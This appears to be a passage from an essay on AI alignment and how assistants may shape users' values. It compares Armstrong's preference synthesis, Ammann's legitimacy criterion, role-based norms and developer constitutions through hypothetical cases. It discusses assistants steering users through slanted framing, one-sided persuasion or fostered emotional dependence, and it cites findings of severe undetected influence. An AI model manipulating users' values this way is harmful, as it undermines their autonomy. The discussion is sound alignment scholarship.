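Alice is also wondering whether to give up meat, and the assistant could write her a 30-page case for doing so. If every claim is true and every step is sound, each page gives her good reasons. But a reader who sees only one side may be convinced because of what the writer chose to include. Alice's preference covers the reasons that change her mind, but whether it also covers how those reasons reached her is unclear. It probably favours telling her that the case is one-sided, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should offer the case unasked, or whether it must also write 30 pages for the other side if it does write one side.

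A divorced man who shares Alice's preference talks to his assistant every evening. The warmer it is, the more he looks forward to talking, and over some months he may come to care less about seeing his friends. Warmth isn't a reason, so on a strict reading his preference forbids any change that warmth produces, and the assistant should treat him coolly. But coolness might make him give up on company altogether, and that change wouldn't rest on a reason either. Friends often change one another through affection, and few people who say they want good reasons for changing mean to object to that.

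The preference excludes lies and hidden pressure, which nearly any rule for assistants would exclude. To apply it to other cases, the assistant has to know what the person counts as a good reason. Wei Dai raised a similar difficulty about Armstrong's plan to have machine learning extend people's preferences to new situations. Dai values positive conscious experiences, but he can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, so he doesn't know how to extend that preference. He thought that people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that an AI would have to learn to do the same. Armstrong replied in 2019 that the problem belonged to an earlier step, working out what a person's concepts refer to, but he agreed that standard machine learning was "not up to the task yet, at all". Language models have since become good at discussing what makes a reason good, but that ability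 isn't enough for them to know which reasons Alice would count as good.

### Preferences with conditions

Conditions can make a meta-preference more informative, and Armstrong usually thinks of meta-preferences as conditional. For example, someone may want to believe a philosophical position if she hears a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if pursuing it leads to disasters. Another person may want to keep a belief even against strong evidence, but drop it if most of her social group does.

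Conditional meta-preferences help because they cover situations that haven't arisen yet. They can also settle conflicts between preferences. Armstrong notes that if a person would always resolve a particular contradiction the same way when asked, the AI can use her answer, at least when she holds that meta-preference strongly and the conflicting preferences weakly.

An AI can check some conditions much more easily than others. Alice's assistant could probably find out whether most of her friends had abandoned a cause. That is the easiest of Armstrong's examples for an AI to check, though it is also the one that fewest people would be proud of. To judge whether an argument is very convincing, the assistant has to predict or observe her reaction, and if it wrote the argument, it helped to produce that reaction.

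A single conditional preference would undo Armstrong's limits on elicitation. Suppose Alice says, in answer to a short question, "If a long theory convinces me, I want to believe it." Her answer falls within his limits, since she gave it quickly, in her ordinary state of mind, and without being swayed. But to act on it, the AI must work out which long theories would convince her and treat her as wanting to believe them, which brings back the lengthy persuasion that the limits were meant to exclude.

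Armstrong replies mainly by restricting the conditions to those that a short stream of information could meet. He also suggests that the clause might cancel itself out, because many different theories can sound convincing. If Alice would be convinced by a long case for giving up meat and also by a long case for eating it, the AI would count her as wanting to believe both, and the two preferences would offset each other.

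Whether the theories cancel depends on which ones the AI considers. Suppose it considers ten, each of which would convince Alice and has a weight of 1. If five favour meat and five oppose it, they cancel. If seven oppose it and three favour it, a weight of 4 remains against meat, although a different list might have reversed the result. In practice, Alice will probably read only one of the ten.

The restriction is more reliable, but it governs only what the AI may treat as evidence of her values, not what it may show her, so it leaves open whether to offer the 30 pages. If she reads them and becomes a convinced vegetarian, an AI that had already fixed her utility function would keep serving her old values, even if she believes she changed her mind for excellent reasons.

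### When people have no view

People lack some meta-preferences because they have never considered the question. Armstrong writes that designers should either let a person's own preferences about the method of preference synthesis alter that method automatically or recognise that they are overriding those preferences with their own judgment. He thinks overriding may be inevitable, since most people "have not thought deeply about preference synthesis".

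In his earlier account, he compared the designers' role to beginning a racing car's design with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, then letting an AI finish it and perhaps overrule them. He called some starting choices somewhat arbitrary, including how strongly a person must hold a meta-preference before it seriously changes the method. He hoped, as with the rest of the method, that every starting point would lead to an acceptable outcome.

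For value change, the differences between acceptable outcomes could be large. One version of the method might let the lonely man spend every evening with his assistant because he enjoys it. Another might steer him towards his friends because he once said he wished he were more sociable. Neither result would be a disaster, but the kind of person he became would depend on which version the designers built.

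Dai objected that such a scheme would fix people's values before they had learned how to settle philosophical questions, and this began a longer exchange with Armstrong. Dai was uncertain about the nature of morality. If there is a true moral theory, for example that only total pleasure and pain matter, then he thought a future in which only a small share of the universe's resources is used according to that theory would be terrible. He preferred not to commit to any plan that assumed there was no such theory.

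Armstrong answered that he would defer to anyone who had a specific theory and compelling reasons to follow it, but he thought this very unlikely. His attitude to most arguments for moral realism, the view that there are moral truths to discover, was "define your terms and start proving your claims". If strong evidence for moral realism turned up, designers could build it into the synthesis, or tell people about it and let them update their preferences.

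Dai said he would worry less if designers used Armstrong's scheme on someone like the philosopher William MacAskill, who has reflected a great deal. But many people's meta-preferences seemed terrible to him. He also thought that people who start from different meta-preferences will end with different values, which can't all be right if moral realism is true. In that case, he argued, preventing a terrible outcome would require "metaphilosophical paternalism", in which someone corrects how people reason about values. Armstrong's scheme doesn't provide for that.

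Armstrong said that he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences when their meta-preferences are terrible, and that he was working on how to handle meta-preferences that are ignorant but confident. This is a reasonable safeguard, but the designers would have to decide whose meta-preferences are ignorant, and a devout woman who wants to resist doubt would probably consider the designers' own meta-preferences ignorant.

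Even MacAskill's meta-preferences would be difficult for an AI to follow. Dai supposed that MacAskill wants to discover his values by doing philosophy, and asked whether the AI would then have to learn to do philosophy. Armstrong said that one could simulate MacAskill until the simulated MacAskill thought he had found a good method. However, Armstrong expected his own system to produce something that MacAskill would find understandable but a bit of a patchwork, and he considered that adequate. Alice's wish to change her mind only for good reasons is a modest version of MacAskill's. To satisfy it, the AI would have to recognise good reasons that she hasn't yet thought of.

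Another commenter thought that designers must at some point hand control to a procedure they specified in advance, and that Armstrong's might already be close to the right kind. Dai replied that he hoped people might one day agree on how to do philosophy, as they now mostly agree on how to do mathematics and science. Failing that, he wanted global coordination, so that competition between developers would not force anyone to fix people's values early. The disagreement is largely about timing. Sketchy meta-preferences matter little if people will have centuries to reflect before anything becomes permanent, but if a system fixes those preferences within a few years, an opinion that someone formed in a few seconds could last indefinitely.

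*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) raises the more practical objection that people often say things about how to reason about preferences that would be "disastrous if implemented". Armstrong's method asks people one short question at a time, and they answer each without their other answers in view. This would work well if people could reliably supply principles for combining their preferences. The author, who is sympathetic to value learning, thinks they can't, and would rather have the AI build an explicit model of the whole person and use it to keep that person's answers consistent.

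"Good reasons" is at least as abstract as "healthy", an example used in the same discussion. A person who says that she wants to stay healthy might be content to become a cyborg if technology advances far enough, but someone who had described the condition of each organ that she wanted to preserve would object. Today both descriptions lead to the same medical advice, so the AI could not tell from either person's behaviour that the descriptions will later lead to different advice.

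A commenter proposed that the AI generate every reasonable interpretation of what a person wants, construct examples on which the interpretations disagree, and ask her about those. For the rent story, it could show Alice two summaries, one opening with the tenant and one with the economist, and ask which she considers fair. This seems a good way to fill everyday gaps. The author doubted that it would go far enough, because people can't reliably put their values into words even with prompting and say foolish things about remote situations to protect their self-image. Alice might also choose the summary that agrees with what she already thinks about rents.

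### Judging how the change came about

If people's meta-preferences are not detailed enough to guide an AI, designers could fall back on a general account of which value changes are acceptable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (Ammann, 2023) argues that values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. On this view, an AI should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

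Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. She applies it to how a person's values changed rather than to the resulting values, because someone whose values have changed will also judge the result by a different standard. In one of her examples, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something. He listens attentively for several weeks and comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but after joining a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. For Ammann, the difference is how far each person directed the process and could still slow, stop or redirect it.

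Ammann's account distinguishes the two women, which a before-and-after comparison could not do. The group that kept the first woman awake and cut her off from her friends had taken control of how her values changed. The second woman read her cousin's book, argued with herself for a year, and could have put the book down at any point. But the account reaches this answer by setting aside the second woman's own rule of keeping outsiders' books away.

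This account also gives an assistant something to check in the lonely man's case, where "good reasons" was little help. The assistant could consider whether he could still easily talk to it less if he wanted to. If its warmth has made that hard, the change in him is less legitimate, even though he started every conversation. The long case against meat would probably pass, since Alice can stop reading. The account is less useful for the summary, because Alice can always read the full story. Either version leaves her in control, so the assistant still has to choose between them.

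Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point that doesn't resolve every case. In her third jazz example, a recommendation system shows Finley many jazz videos, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley had no prior interest in jazz, the company's commercial aims partly shaped the system, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. But the system's influence is nothing like the cult's coercion, and Ammann leaves the case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Most influence from AI assistants will probably look more like Finley's case than Elsa's.

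Ammann's conditions are also hard to reconcile with instructions like Alice's to refuse her later requests, because such an instruction is designed to make her less able to change course. A reader of Ammann's work compared such cases to a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might reasonably want to cross it, and might be glad afterwards, although she could not turn back in the middle. Ammann acknowledged the point. She replied that judging changes by their legitimacy will sometimes mean missing good ones, but that giving up this standard risks much worse outcomes. Supporters of self-binding directives might think that they are the ones who would miss the good changes.

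She also gives a reason to be wary of simply collecting more detailed preferences. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, she argues that when people spell out a value, especially as a number, they notice less of what the stated version leaves out and become worse at noticing that anything is missing. For example, students and teachers who concentrate on grades may lose sight of curiosity. An AI that pursues a stated value more efficiently than people do would speed up this narrowing. If it suggested hobbies that fit the values a man already has, he might never discover new ones.

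A long questionnaire about what counts as a good reason could have the same effect. It would give Alice's assistant much more guidance, but she might start to judge her changes of mind by the questionnaire. Ammann says only that spelling out values tends to narrow attention, and a person who regularly reviewed her answers might avoid that narrowing.

### Norms for the assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) rejects preferences altogether as the target for assistants that help people across many areas of life. Carroll also led the work on changing reward functions, and Franklin and Ashton led the work that supplied much of the vocabulary for preference change.

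Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some changes in preference are easy to handle. If a person's preferences change only because she learned a fact, an AI can aim for what she would want if she were better informed, and might even aim for what she would want after thinking harder. But people also change through drift, deliberate effort, or experiences that transform them, and the resulting preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this genuine value change. Alice's preference for good reasons is of limited use here, because there may be no reason that makes the new values better than the old.

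Their alternative is to align an AI with the standards that suit its role. They argue that developers already do this without describing it that way. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would like to receive it themselves. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It sometimes puts her values ahead of her immediate requests. It also lets those values change through "normatively acceptable forms of exploration, reflection, volition, or even drift", without manipulating or restricting them.

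This approach has an advantage for the rent story because editors and librarians already have norms for such work. An assistant could follow them by attributing each claim to whoever made it and saying which points are disputed, without knowing what Alice considers a good reason. Roles help less with the long argument. A debating coach should supply a one-sided case on request, a tutor should probably supply both sides, and a general assistant may be either from one hour to the next. With the lonely man, the question is whether the assistant's role includes being a companion. People disagree about that, and a company that sells companionship has a financial interest in the answer.

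Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have the definitive standards. They think society will have to decide on them through agreement among the people affected, and they mention moral graph elicitation as a step in that direction. But the phrase "normatively acceptable" depends on somebody having already distinguished good ways of changing from bad ones. They cite Ammann at that point, and elsewhere they say it is not obvious how to draw the distinction. So their approach mostly changes who draws the distinction, without settling how to draw it.

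For Ammann, a person must be able to stop or redirect the process at any point, but her opinion about which kinds of influence are acceptable has no special standing. Under a role-based standard, a good assistant should understand and respect that opinion, but the agreed norm takes precedence where the two conflict. Both approaches leave her more say than the constraints that Kanwal and Tran chose themselves, because Ammann requires her continuing control and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give her a voice in setting the norms.

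### The standards developers use now

Companies that run assistants can't wait for such an agreement, and they have published their own standards. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (lead authors Askell and Carlsmith, 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and is used in training them. It defines helpfulness as reflecting care for people's "deep interests and intentions", not only following instructions or pleasing the user.

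That test resembles asking what a person would endorse on reflection, since it goes beyond her request to something she may never have put into words. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. The two aims are compatible for most requests, but they can conflict in the lonely man's case if he plainly wants another evening of warm conversation and the model suspects he would be better off calling a friend.

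When nobody has asked a lonely man how he wants to change, the model has to judge. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and compares Claude to an experienced professional whom an employer trusts to work without a checklist. Anthropic warns that if developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. It also acknowledges that judgment is less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate than rules. So the man may never learn what the model took his deep interests to be, and then he can't correct it.

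Anthropic says rules make most sense when errors would do serious harm, when the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Influence on users' values arguably meets some of these conditions. In the severe cases that Sharma and colleagues found, from shortly before the constitution was published, neither the user's request nor her approval would have revealed the problem.

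OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025), the company commits not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". This commitment concerns targeted or large-scale abuse. It would rule out a campaign to shift voters' opinions about rent caps through slanted summaries, but it doesn't specify which true fact a model should put first for Alice.

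Elsewhere, OpenAI relies on defaults. When it announced an earlier revision, it described its models' usual style as warm, empathetic and helpful, and said the document explained how this style can be adapted. It also embraced intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions, which favours giving Alice her 30 pages if she asks for them. A user who says nothing gets the default, so the lonely man gets warmth unless something leads the model to adapt. If he doesn't object, nobody can tell whether he approves of the warmth's effect on him or hasn't noticed it.

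Inferring a user's deep interests and setting a sensible default both depend on a guess about what people in general would want. Such guesses can be good. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an agent that knew nothing about the subject did almost as well as one that had seen her earlier choices. If preferences about value change work the same way, a well-chosen standard might serve most people nearly as well as asking them. But it would poorly serve people with unusual views, such as the bipolar patient who values being manic or the novelist who wants to keep her inner conflicts. These people have the most to gain from an AI that learns how each person wants to change.

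An assistant can also ask the person directly. If the lonely man mentions that he has been turning down invitations, it could say it has noticed and ask whether he would like it to point this out in future. The question is short enough to meet Armstrong's standard, and his answer would be a real preference about how he changes. The assistant would still have to decide how warmly to put it.
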